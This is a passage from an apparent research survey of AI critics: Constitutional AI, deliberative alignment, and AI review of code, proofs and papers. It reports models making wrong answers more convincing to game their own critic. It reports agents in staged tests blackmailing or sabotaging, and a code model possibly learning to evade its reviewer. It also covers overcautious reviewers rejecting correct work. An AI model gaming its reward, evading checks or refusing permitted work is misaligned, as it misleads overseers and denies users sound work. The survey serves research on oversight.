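A penalty for straying from the starting model could not replace the anchors. Chen and Pan tried seven settings, from no penalty to a strong one. Weak penalties let quality fall, and strong ones prevented most of the learning. The captured images were still typical of what the original model could produce, so the penalty held back both good and bad changes. The anchors also worked on a second image model, Show-o2. Training it with the locked critic alone lowered its GenEval score from 0.730 to 0.694, while the full method raised it to 0.792.

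### What carries over to text

Exploitation happens in text as well. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen model answer grade-school math questions and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it accepted. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers that the model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The original model, without this training, approved 89% of the wrong answers produced after training, compared with 65% of those produced before. That critic had not changed, so the answers must have become more convincing. When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, the exploitation occurred in three of five runs.

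The room for capture depends on how often the generator is wrong. Using the formula for the acceptance rate,

*a* − *p* = (1 − *p*)·*f* − *p*·(1 − *t*) ≤ 1 − *p*

The gap by which the acceptance rate exceeds true accuracy therefore can't be larger than the share of wrong answers. In Zhou's main experiment, this limit was 79 percentage points and the gap reached 74. When the model could reason at length and started at 84% accuracy, the limit was 16 points and the gap reached 9.

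The same thing can happen with a separate judge, as in the previous section. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91% during training, but the model's most likely answers did not become detectably more accurate. Randomly sampled answers became 13–23 percentage points more accurate in two of the setups, mainly because the model more consistently gave the answer it already favored.

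The evidence on rewriting in text is weaker. The always-yes collapse fits that explanation, but neither Dash and colleagues nor Zhou ran a matched comparison of shared and frozen critics. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies text models that reward themselves without labels and finds another risk of shared weights: updates from different problems push the model in a common direction, so a bad habit can spread across all of them. Removing that common direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The experiment tested the effect of sharing across problems, so it doesn't show how much sharing weights with the critic contributes to collapse.

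Chen and Pan note that locking the critic and adding outside anchors remain well defined for image models that, like most text models, build their output one piece at a time, because both methods need only a score for each output. Scoring noisier versions of an output doesn't carry over directly, so they suggest scoring unfinished outputs instead. They tested none of this and don't claim that the repair would work for text. *JURY-RL* (2026) offers some indirect support for using outside evidence. Rewards based on a formal proof checker steadily improved math performance, while rewards based on the model's own certainty led to collapse after an early gain.

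For questions with a single short answer, Zhou found a method that needs no outside scores, in which the critic must write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's. This cut *f* on the captured answers to about 1%, from 72% when the prompt only told the critic to recompute. In a stricter version, the critic never saw the generator's answer. When Zhou used this version as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The critic could solve about 93% of these problems by itself. On programming tasks that the critic was too weak to solve, writing its own solution first made it a slightly worse critic.

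The one-in-sixteen rate is also untested outside images. It suited two image models whose outside panel could score an image in seconds. For a coding agent, the outside score might come from a long test run or an engineer's review, and the right share of patches to check would depend on how long that scoring takes, what it costs, and how reliable it is.

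## Critique and revision under a written constitution

Developers can give a critic written principles to apply, instead of relying on whatever standard it absorbed in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels on harm, so they wrote a short list of principles and had a model apply them.

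### From a harmful answer to a reward

The pipeline starts with a model that human feedback has trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm.

1. The model answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful output, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi.
2. The pipeline draws one of 16 principles at random. The model critiques its answer under that principle and then rewrites the answer. This happens four times per prompt, with a new draw each time.
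3. A pretrained model trains on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both, along with a randomly drawn principle, and picks the less harmful one.
5. These verdicts train a preference model, whose score is the reward for reinforcement learning.

The pipeline relies on a single model's judgment in steps 2, 4 and 5. No step compares a revision with the original answer, so a bad rewrite goes straight into the training data. Each of the 182,831 pairs in step 4 gets one verdict under one principle. The preference model then condenses these verdicts into one score. The pipeline depends most on this critic because nothing later in training corrects it.

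People wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the model what to do, and 42,496 of the harmful prompts. They also supplied 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, which went into the same preference model. Crowdworkers then compared the finished models and rated the constitutional ones less harmful than models trained on human harm labels. The test somewhat favored the constitutional models because crowdworkers were instructed to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had rewarded evasiveness.

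### Does the critique do any work?

Bai and colleagues tested step 2 without the critique by asking the model to revise its answer directly. They scored the results with a separate preference model trained on human comparisons. Revisions that followed a critique scored as less harmful than direct revisions for small models, but the critique made almost no difference for large models.

The largest model's critiques were also often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store and the model gives practical tips, which the first revision removes. In the second critique, the model writes that the new answer is perfect. In the fourth, it writes that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned children.

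A good revision can follow a poor critique because the revision request includes an instruction to remove harmful content, which a model that recognizes harm can follow without a critique. The large models were therefore still judging harm, but they seem to have done most of this while rewriting. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if the revision would have been about as good without the critique, the critique is weak evidence of why the model made its changes.

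The scores may understate the benefit of critiques for large models, since Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores become less reliable at higher values. Still, the result fits the earlier evidence that simply asking a model to revise can account for much of the gain from critique. *Reward Engine* (2026) also makes this point.

Tests on small models show how either the critique or the revision can fail. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) removed the refusal behavior from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had them answer 90 harmful prompts and critique and revise their answers, without any training. Revision made the answers of the two Llama-based models much less harmful. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify the harm, and some critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified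 the harm correctly, but in revising its answers it added a warning and left the harmful content in place.

Removing the refusals had damaged some of these models, so the failure rates may not apply to ordinary ones. Without its refusals, Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether a situation was wrong, but it could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. Constitutional AI uses open-ended critiques and multiple-choice comparisons, so a model could do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

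Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran the full training process on Llama 3-8B, with GPT-4o supplying the preference labels in the second stage. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, and a helpfulness score fell by 9.8%. Some outputs also got stuck repeating polite closing sentences. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, which the model had learned to imitate. The model critiqued its answers for harm, and no other step checked the revisions before training. Because the labels came from GPT-4o and Zhang didn't test the steps separately, the drop in harmful answers can't be credited to self-critique alone.

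### How Anthropic uses the method now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses this constitution to write training conversations and to rank possible responses.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes one dataset made this way, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. Claude drafts a response, reviews the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and rewrites the response. Kutasov and colleagues tested the trained models in staged scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models trained on responses that skipped the review and rewrite misbehaved in 19% of cases, compared with about 1% for models trained on the rewritten responses. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in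 22% of cases before the training, so nearly all of the dataset's benefit depended on the review and rewrite.

This is stronger evidence than the 2022 scores because the test measured behavior in situations very different from the training conversations. But Claude reviewed and rewrote in a single step, so the result doesn't show whether a written critique improves the rewrite when the model already has the relevant text in its context. Kutasov and colleagues also expect that newer models could combine the draft and the rewrite, which would fit the 2022 finding that larger models need the separate critique less.

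Using a critic as a filter worked much less well. Kutasov and colleagues trained on about 10,000 conversations that closely resembled the test scenarios, keeping only those in which a model judge confirmed that the assistant had behaved properly. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering by the preference model's score did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at recognizing the right behavior in these situations, which would mean that the critic shared the weakness it was meant to correct.

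### What over-training revealed

When Bai and colleagues trained their models with too much reinforcement learning, the models became overly harsh toward people who sent harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea and then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were. This looks like the overoptimization seen with other fixed critics. The preference model probably scored reassuring language somewhat higher whether or not it suited the question.

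The 16 principles did not prevent this. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of them to discourage accusatory answers, and the models seemed to improve. The feedback model was usually almost certain of its choice after reasoning step by step, so they also limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduced how strongly each verdict counted.

In a standard preference model, if the training label gives answer A a probability π of being better than answer B, the ideal difference between their scores is

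score of A − score of B = log(π / (1 − π))

The difference is 4.6 at 99% and 0.4 at 60%, so the limit shrinks the effect of a very confident verdict about elevenfold, whether the verdict is right or wrong. This makes training less extreme, but it doesn't change which answer wins. Bai and colleagues judged most of these remedies by reading the outputs, so the size of each benefit is unknown.

### Sixteen principles, one reader

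A feedback model that misses a problem under one principle might catch it under another, so a list of principles can look like a panel of critics. Whether another principle helps depends on why the model missed the problem.

Adding principles to a constitution can make up for gaps in the text, but it can't correct a false belief that the critic brings to every principle. Suppose the code reviewer has 16 principles, including three about protecting user data, limiting access and rejecting insecure code. If it overlooks a missing permission check while applying a principle about readability, one of those three may help it notice the problem. But if it believes that the web framework checks permissions by default, it will approve the patch under all three.

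A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the reviewer scores a patch under each of *n* principles, the scores are equally reliable, and the errors in any two have correlation ρ. Averaging them reduces error as much as averaging this many independent scores:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

With 16 principles and ρ = 0.5, that is about 1.9. Even with ρ = 0.1, it is only 6.4.

Constitutional AI draws one of its 16 principles at random for each judgment, so the averaging happens across many examples as the preference model trains. This tends to cancel out quirks in how the feedback model reads any one principle, but a mistake it makes under every principle becomes part of the reward. Random draws also often miss the relevant principle. If only one of the 16 covers a particular harm, the chance that it comes up in four rounds of revision is 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%. Kutasov and colleagues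 avoided this problem by giving Claude the relevant section of the constitution.

Bai and colleagues found that increasing the number of principles did not noticeably improve the harmlessness scores of the revisions. This gives little support to the idea that more principles mean more critics, but it doesn't test the idea directly, because each revision used only one principle and the pipeline never combined several judgments of the same answer. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to produce more varied revisions, which would help later training, but did not measure this. In the comparison stage, they found that using all 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one, but reported no measurement of this effect.

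A single principle can be effective if the model already understands what it means. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, found that the largest dialogue models could learn to be harmless from one general principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. More detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model given a general principle fills in the meaning from its training data, and that any resulting bias is hard to detect before deployment.

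A long list leaves some of the same uncertainty. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a constitutionally trained model follows each principle. OpenAI has since built a test of this kind for its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), has 596 prompts covering 225 clauses. A single model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the whole Model Spec and grades each response five times, and the median is used as the final grade.

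Repeated grading helps with random mistakes. If the grader has an independent 20% chance of misjudging a response each time, the median of five grades is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if the grader misunderstands the clause, all five grades will probably be wrong. Guo and Wolfe address this by giving the grader a short rubric for each prompt and checking its verdicts on sample responses against human labels. They found that the rubrics made grading more accurate, although in theory the Model Spec should be enough by itself.

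GPT-5 Thinking, which did the grading, also got the highest compliance score of the six models compared, 89%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. It may follow the document best, but its score could also have been inflated if it misread the document the same way when answering and when grading.

Having several models read the same text is a better test of its clarity. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares verdicts from different companies' models, traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution, and drafts a correction for a person to review. Models from one family are unsuitable for this test because they may share a misreading.

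### A judge that holds the policy

In constitutional AI as Bai and colleagues described it, the principles shape the training data, but the trained model never has to learn their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the policy directly. A reasoning model answers safety-related prompts that include the relevant policy, and it refers to the policy in its reasoning. A judge model, also given the policy, filters these examples. The developers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the filtered examples, so it learns to recall and apply the rules without seeing them. In the final stage, the same judge supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

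The method needs no human-labeled answers, so it relies heavily on the judge. Suppose the policy allows general information about locks but forbids instructions for breaking into a particular house, and the judge wrongly treats all questions about locks as forbidden. The filter then keeps refusals of harmless questions, the model learns to imitate them in the first stage of training, and the reward reinforces them in the second.

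Outside tests would probably reveal an error as broad as that one. OpenAI's o1 model, trained this way, did better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules) and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, accepts that the method works well for this purpose but worries about relying on it for more capable models. If the model that judges the outputs starts with a flawed understanding, training could entrench and enlarge the flaw. Human checks afterward would catch only the problems that people can recognize in the outputs. OpenAI's tests can't settle that concern, because they measured compliance with known rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls such techniques helpful but "not a complete solution", since a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong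 reasons.

### A self-critic that learns from checkable tasks

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, combines written standards with a critic that keeps learning. On tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the model uses rubrics to compare pairs of its own responses. Moonshot keeps training the critic on the model's current responses to tasks that a program can check, such as math problems. The program's results provide outside evidence that can counter always-yes collapse, like the labelled examples in Dash and colleagues' experiments.

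How well this carries over to other tasks is uncertain. Practice on patches with automated tests might make a code reviewer better at finding crashes but not at judging whether an error message will confuse customers. Learning from checkable tasks also can't fix a flaw in the rubrics. K2's rubrics penalize phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favor a single clear answer, and Moonshot acknowledges that the model may overstate its certainty as a result.

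### What people can inspect

K2's overconfidence also illustrates the best argument for written standards, because anyone who reads the rubrics can predict it. Human labels are much harder to inspect, since no one can read tens of thousands of them and work out everything a model will learn from them. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers, and the models learned to be evasive although nobody had written that down as a rule.

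Written principles are also easier to change. Bai and colleagues could edit the wording when their models became too harsh, then have the feedback model produce new labels, without hiring people to compare answers again. OpenAI argues that explicit rules give people something to debate, whereas an instruction such as "be helpful and safe" leaves the model to decide where the limits are. These advantages over human feedback matter more as models produce more work than people could label.

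But the published text is only part of the critic's standard, because the reward depends on how a model interprets that text. Someone reading a clear rule about permissions can't tell from it that the reviewer misapplies it. Bai and colleagues warned that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed. Kutasov and colleagues still list keeping rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

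Some of the saved labor could go into checking the verdicts. Reviewing a random 1% of the 182,831 harm comparisons would take about 1,800 human judgments. If the feedback model were wrong 10% of the time, that sample would estimate its error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, assuming the reviewers were right. The sample would probably miss a misreading that affected only one comparison in 10,000, even though reinforcement learning might later make that kind of answer common.

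## AI review of code, proofs and research papers

An AI code reviewer usually starts by commenting on proposed changes while a person decides whether to merge them. It becomes a gate when its approval is enough to let a change through. A team can choose this in its settings, or it can happen gradually as people stop reading the changes it has approved.

In about a year, GitHub's Copilot reviewer went from commenting on code changes to being able to approve them. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) announced that teams could have it comment automatically on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) without adding any rule about merging. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to bots' pull requests, including those from Copilot's own coding agent. Five days later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that Copilot's approval can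 count toward the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new commits cancel an approval. But if a repository requires one approval and its administrators turn the option on, a change can merge without any person approving it.

Code review can also lapse gradually, without anyone deciding to drop it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells to this market, in which merges with no review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI, because reviewers couldn't keep up.

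In a LeadDev survey sponsored by the AI review vendor CodeRabbit, 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). 82% also said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests.

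In the same survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This check catches false rejections but not false acceptances, because it doesn't cover wrong patches that the tool fails to flag.

### Training a critic on inserted bugs

OpenAI built one of the first strong code critics purely as an adviser. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that comments on code, to help the people who graded ChatGPT's answers. A grader who doesn't know whether a program has a bug can't easily tell a good critique from a confident wrong one. The training therefore used programs with known bugs:

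1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to a program that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that the current critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the program, rating whether each one caught the bug, whether it invented problems, and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.

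CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent problems than people did. A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms, so McAleese and colleagues added a search that generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest score. The score is the reward model's rating plus a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. Raising the bonus gives longer critiques, with more real bugs and more false alarms.

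Some contractors started from a critique drafted by CriticGPT. They wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did, but they caught only about as many bugs as CriticGPT by itself. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly removed false alarms rather than catching bugs it had missed.

### Why a good adviser can be a poor gate

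OpenAI's later code reviewer deliberately misses some bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain the choice in terms of precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, and recall, the share of real bugs that it comments on. Developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so the team put precision first and accepted somewhat lower recall. A comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

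P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug at review saves an hour of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should then comment only when it is at least 38% sure of a bug. If it is 30% sure that a permission check is missing, it should not comment. This is reasonable when a colleague will also read the patch.

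If nobody else will read the code and a missed bug wastes ten hours, then by the same formula the reviewer should comment whenever it is more than about 5% sure there is a bug. A team that starts treating the old reviewer's silence as approval is still using a threshold that made sense only because someone else was checking.

Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer they ship separate from the checks they use to train code-writing models. The training checks can be over-sensitive because they are meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. Using one verifier for both jobs could also teach the code-writing models overly cautious or stylized habits that the verifier rates highly but developers find annoying.

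The shipped reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. These rates are good evidence that the comments are useful, but they don't show how many bugs remained in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that received no comment.

The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, and Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure whether it is learning to get around its own checks. They instead track whether the reviewer finds useful problems about as often in Codex's code as in people's, and so far it does. But when they cut the reviewer's computing budget, its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. They also warn that teams may start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

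### The same model can be strict or lax

AI reviewers can reject a lot of correct work even when they approve few errors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on hardware modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each of the 114 specifications came with one correct module and one buggy module, and most of the bugs were real mistakes by other language models. Reviewers saw one module at a time and couldn't run it. Eleven of the 12 models approved at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the models' rejection rates for correct modules ranged from 2% to 59%.

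*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Although the reviewers could read the whole codebase and run their own tests, they approved 45–78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and its effort setting, and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones.

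| Task and reviewer | Wrong work approved | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 2% |
| Hardware, GPT-4.1 | 2% | 59% |
| Hardware, Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 41% |
| Django, Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort | 78% | 6% |
| Django, Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 51% | 11% |
| Django, Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 45% | 6% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 was one of the most accurate reviewers of hardware modules but the most lenient reviewer of Django patches. The hardware modules were at most 134 lines long and came with a full specification, whereas reviewers of the Django patches had to work out what each patch should do from a bug report alone. The Django sample also left out every wrong patch that the ordinary tests had caught, so only the subtler ones remained.

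Measured error rates also depend on how correctness is judged. For 32 of the 55 wrong Django patches, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checked, so some of the false acceptances may have been reasonable. (Shen's company also makes a tool that uses AI review as a gate.) Mahmud found a similar problem in the hardware tests, where six "buggy" modules had failed only because of simulator quirks. These modules accounted for half of the apparent misses until Mahmud removed them.

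Under Aksu's rule, GPT-4.1's approval of a hardware module multiplies the odds that the module is correct by about 24, close to Haiku's 28, although both figures are based on only a few misses. GPT-4.1's approvals are therefore informative, but it rejects most correct modules, so a retry loop would discard them and engineers would soon ignore its objections. For Opus on the Django patches, the multiplier is only about 2. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django, then 83% of incoming patches are correct, compared with 91% of those that Opus approves at high effort.

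Mahmud traced the false rejections to misapplied language rules, requirements that weren't in the specification, and objections to legal but unfamiliar constructs. The prompt also warned models not to assume that valid syntax meant correct behavior, which may have made them stricter. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. When models gave the verdict first, their subsequent reasoning sometimes contradicted it. A majority vote over five answers from the same model didn't help, because all five agreed on more than 90% of the modules.

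Raising the effort setting reduced false acceptances of the Django patches for all three models. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step on 18 of the 90 patches and approved all 18, including six that were wrong. A team that lowers the setting to save money may therefore get a critic that approves easy-looking patches with almost no checking.

### A proof verifier that could not approve

A proof of an open problem may have no test suite or answer key to check it against. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system of AI agents built to work on one such problem, which is how much of a two-way conversation an adversary can erase before the message is lost. The answer is known to lie between 3/5 and 2/3 of the communication. Three models checked each claimed proof, and all three had to approve it. The system counted a crashed verifier or an unreadable answer as a rejection.

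Approval was impossible in 10 of the 12 cases that reached the verifiers, because the system counted a failed check as a rejection and required unanimous approval. Each rule is sensible by itself, since a crash shouldn't let an unchecked proof through and unanimity is a cautious standard. In all 10 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 returned an error or no output the program could read. The system stored these failures in the same form as mathematical objections, so the runs seemed to finish normally.

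This verifier approved nothing in those ten cases, so *t* and *f* were both zero, the opposite of a stub that approves everything. Even occasional failures add up when every verifier must approve a proof. If each of three verifiers randomly failed to answer 5% of the time, the system would reject 14% of correct proofs for that reason alone.

Requiring the verifiers to agree still had value. In three cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro approved a proof and praised it for resolving the problem, but GPT-5.4 rejected it. If Gemini had been the only verifier, the system would have announced a solution each time. No expert has judged these proofs.

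The rejections also affected the library of lemmas (intermediate results) that the system kept for later attempts, because it collected lemmas from the verifiers' critiques as well as from the proofs. To show that a proof fails, a critique might point out that the proof's own equation gives *p* = 3/7. The system would then store *p* = 3/7 as a result, without the argument it came from. Critiques supplied 24 of the 93 lemmas, and about 12% of the library's answers to later queries cited at least one of these.

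The library stored statements taken out of context, not the verdicts themselves, and some of the statements were true but useless. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the statements misled later attempts. They suggest labeling lemmas that come from a refutation and recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection.

### Reviewing research papers

Scientific conferences have tried AI reviewers mainly as advisers. At the AAAI-26 conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation, alongside at least two human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* by having a model plant 783 errors in published papers. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. It caught 76% of correctness errors, its best category, and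 45% of errors about a paper's significance, its worst. The stage that looked specifically for significance problems had caught 53% of those errors, so some of its findings dropped out before the final review.

The planted errors measure only misses, but a survey of authors and committee members gives some idea of the false alarms. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but also more likely to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) likewise found AI reviewers strong on fact-checking and weaker on judging novelty and theory.

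An AI review comes closer to being a gate when it includes a score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews from ICLR 2026, about 21% of which a detector had labeled as AI-generated. AI reviewers gave average scores of 7.3 (GPT) and 6.1 (Claude), compared with 4.3 from people. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Having a model rewrite a paper without adding any new science also raised its AI scores.

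On papers that had both kinds of review, average human scores predicted the final decision better than average AI scores (AUC 0.822 against 0.710). The people making the decisions relied on the human reviews, which weakens this evidence. Inflated AI scores are a more serious problem for a gate, because a fixed cutoff that suited human reviewers would let far more papers through. Autonomous research systems, which draft, critique and revise papers in a loop, depend even more on the AI's judgment because they have no human reviewer by default.

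### Human sign-off after an AI verdict

Suppose an AI reviewer approves 45 of 100 wrong patches, as Opus did at its best, and a person reading carefully and working alone would approve 30. If the person reads everything the AI approves and their errors are independent, about 14 wrong patches get through. If the person accepts half of the AI's approvals without reading the patches, about 29 get through, and if they accept all of them that way, 45 do. Once the person defers to the AI more than about half of the time, more wrong patches get through than if there were no AI reviewer.

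It is also too optimistic to assume that AI and human reviewers miss bugs independently. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs from the history of real software projects. The best one found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64% of those discovered after merging. Bugs that people miss therefore seem harder for AI too, though the two groups of bugs may also differ in other ways.

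People who see an AI review tend to focus on the issues it raises. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-generated reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. Similarly, members of the CriticGPT teams rarely went beyond the critic's list.

Scrutiny of AI-written code can also fade with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

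Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they did not measure code quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved. The two trends are also not fully independent, because an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. The study measured trust in AI-written code, which may differ from trust in an AI reviewer's verdict.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily check everything an agent does as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most AI-generated code often approved at least one kind of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers.

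Peer reviewers seem less inclined to defer to AI, by their own account. Only 13.8% of the AAAI-26 committee members surveyed said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 in which paper scores were almost identical whether reviewers had to avoid language models or could use them for limited help. But 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using one anyway, which weakens the comparison. The experiment also didn't show reviewers an AI verdict they could defer to.

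People find it hardest to avoid deferring to an AI when it does something they rarely do themselves. Scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) were impressed that AI reviewers had read the authors' code. One scientist thought an AI reviewer's finding was correct but couldn't be certain without having gone through all the code.

None of these studies isolates how much an AI approval changes a person's verdict. Copilot now includes its assessment in the overview comment of every review, so a person may well see it before reading the code. A direct test would hide that assessment from a random half of human reviewers and compare how many wrong patches each half approves.

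## What acceptance rates can and cannot show

A gate's acceptance rate comes from its logs, without anyone checking which outputs were correct, so it can't show whether the critic can tell good work from bad.

Suppose the coding agent writes 1,000 patches, of which 900 are correct (*p* = 0.9), and three different reviewers judge them.

| Reviewer | *t* | *f* | Correct patches approved | Wrong patches approved | Acceptance rate | Wrong share of approved patches |
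|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.99 | 0.10 | 891 | 10 | 90.1% | 1.1% |
| Random | 0.901 | 0.901 | 811 | 90 | 90.1% | 10% |
| Backward | 0.89 | 1 | 801 | 100 | 90.1% | 11.1% |

The random reviewer approves 90.1% of patches without reading them, and the backward reviewer rejects only correct patches. A dashboard would show the same 90.1% acceptance rate for all three reviewers.

The formula *a* = *p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f* has three unknowns, and the logs supply only *a*. Knowing *p* as well still leaves two unknowns, but it does set a lower limit on *f*. Correct patches can contribute at most *p* to the acceptance rate, so the rest must come from wrong ones:

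*f* ≥ (*a* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If spot checks show that 70% of patches are correct and the reviewer approves 95%, *f* is at least 83%. This lower limit is useful only when *a* is well above *p*. For the three reviewers in the table, the lower limit is 1%.

A critic's accuracy can mislead in the same way. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, had investment bankers judge whether agents' work met 2,464 criteria. The work met 66.3% of them, so a critic that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without catching any failures. Dücker and colleagues therefore score critics on how well they find the unmet criteria. *VerifierBench* uses *t* − *f*, the quantity called *J* earlier, which is zero for any critic that ignores the work. *J* is 0.89 for the careful reviewer, 0 for the random one and −0.11 for the backward one. Measuring *J* requires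 some outputs known to be correct and some known to be wrong.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a gate whose acceptance rate was misleading. An AI agent took orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and its automated gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The model judge had noticed many such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But its scores weren't connected to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a hard-coded rule. The same gate accepted 68% of an earlier set of 381 conversations. In all 121 failures the agent had simply not responded, so the lower acceptance rate was not evidence of a strict critic.

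### Correcting the rate for known errors

A team that has measured *t* and *f* can rearrange the formula to estimate the base rate:

*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

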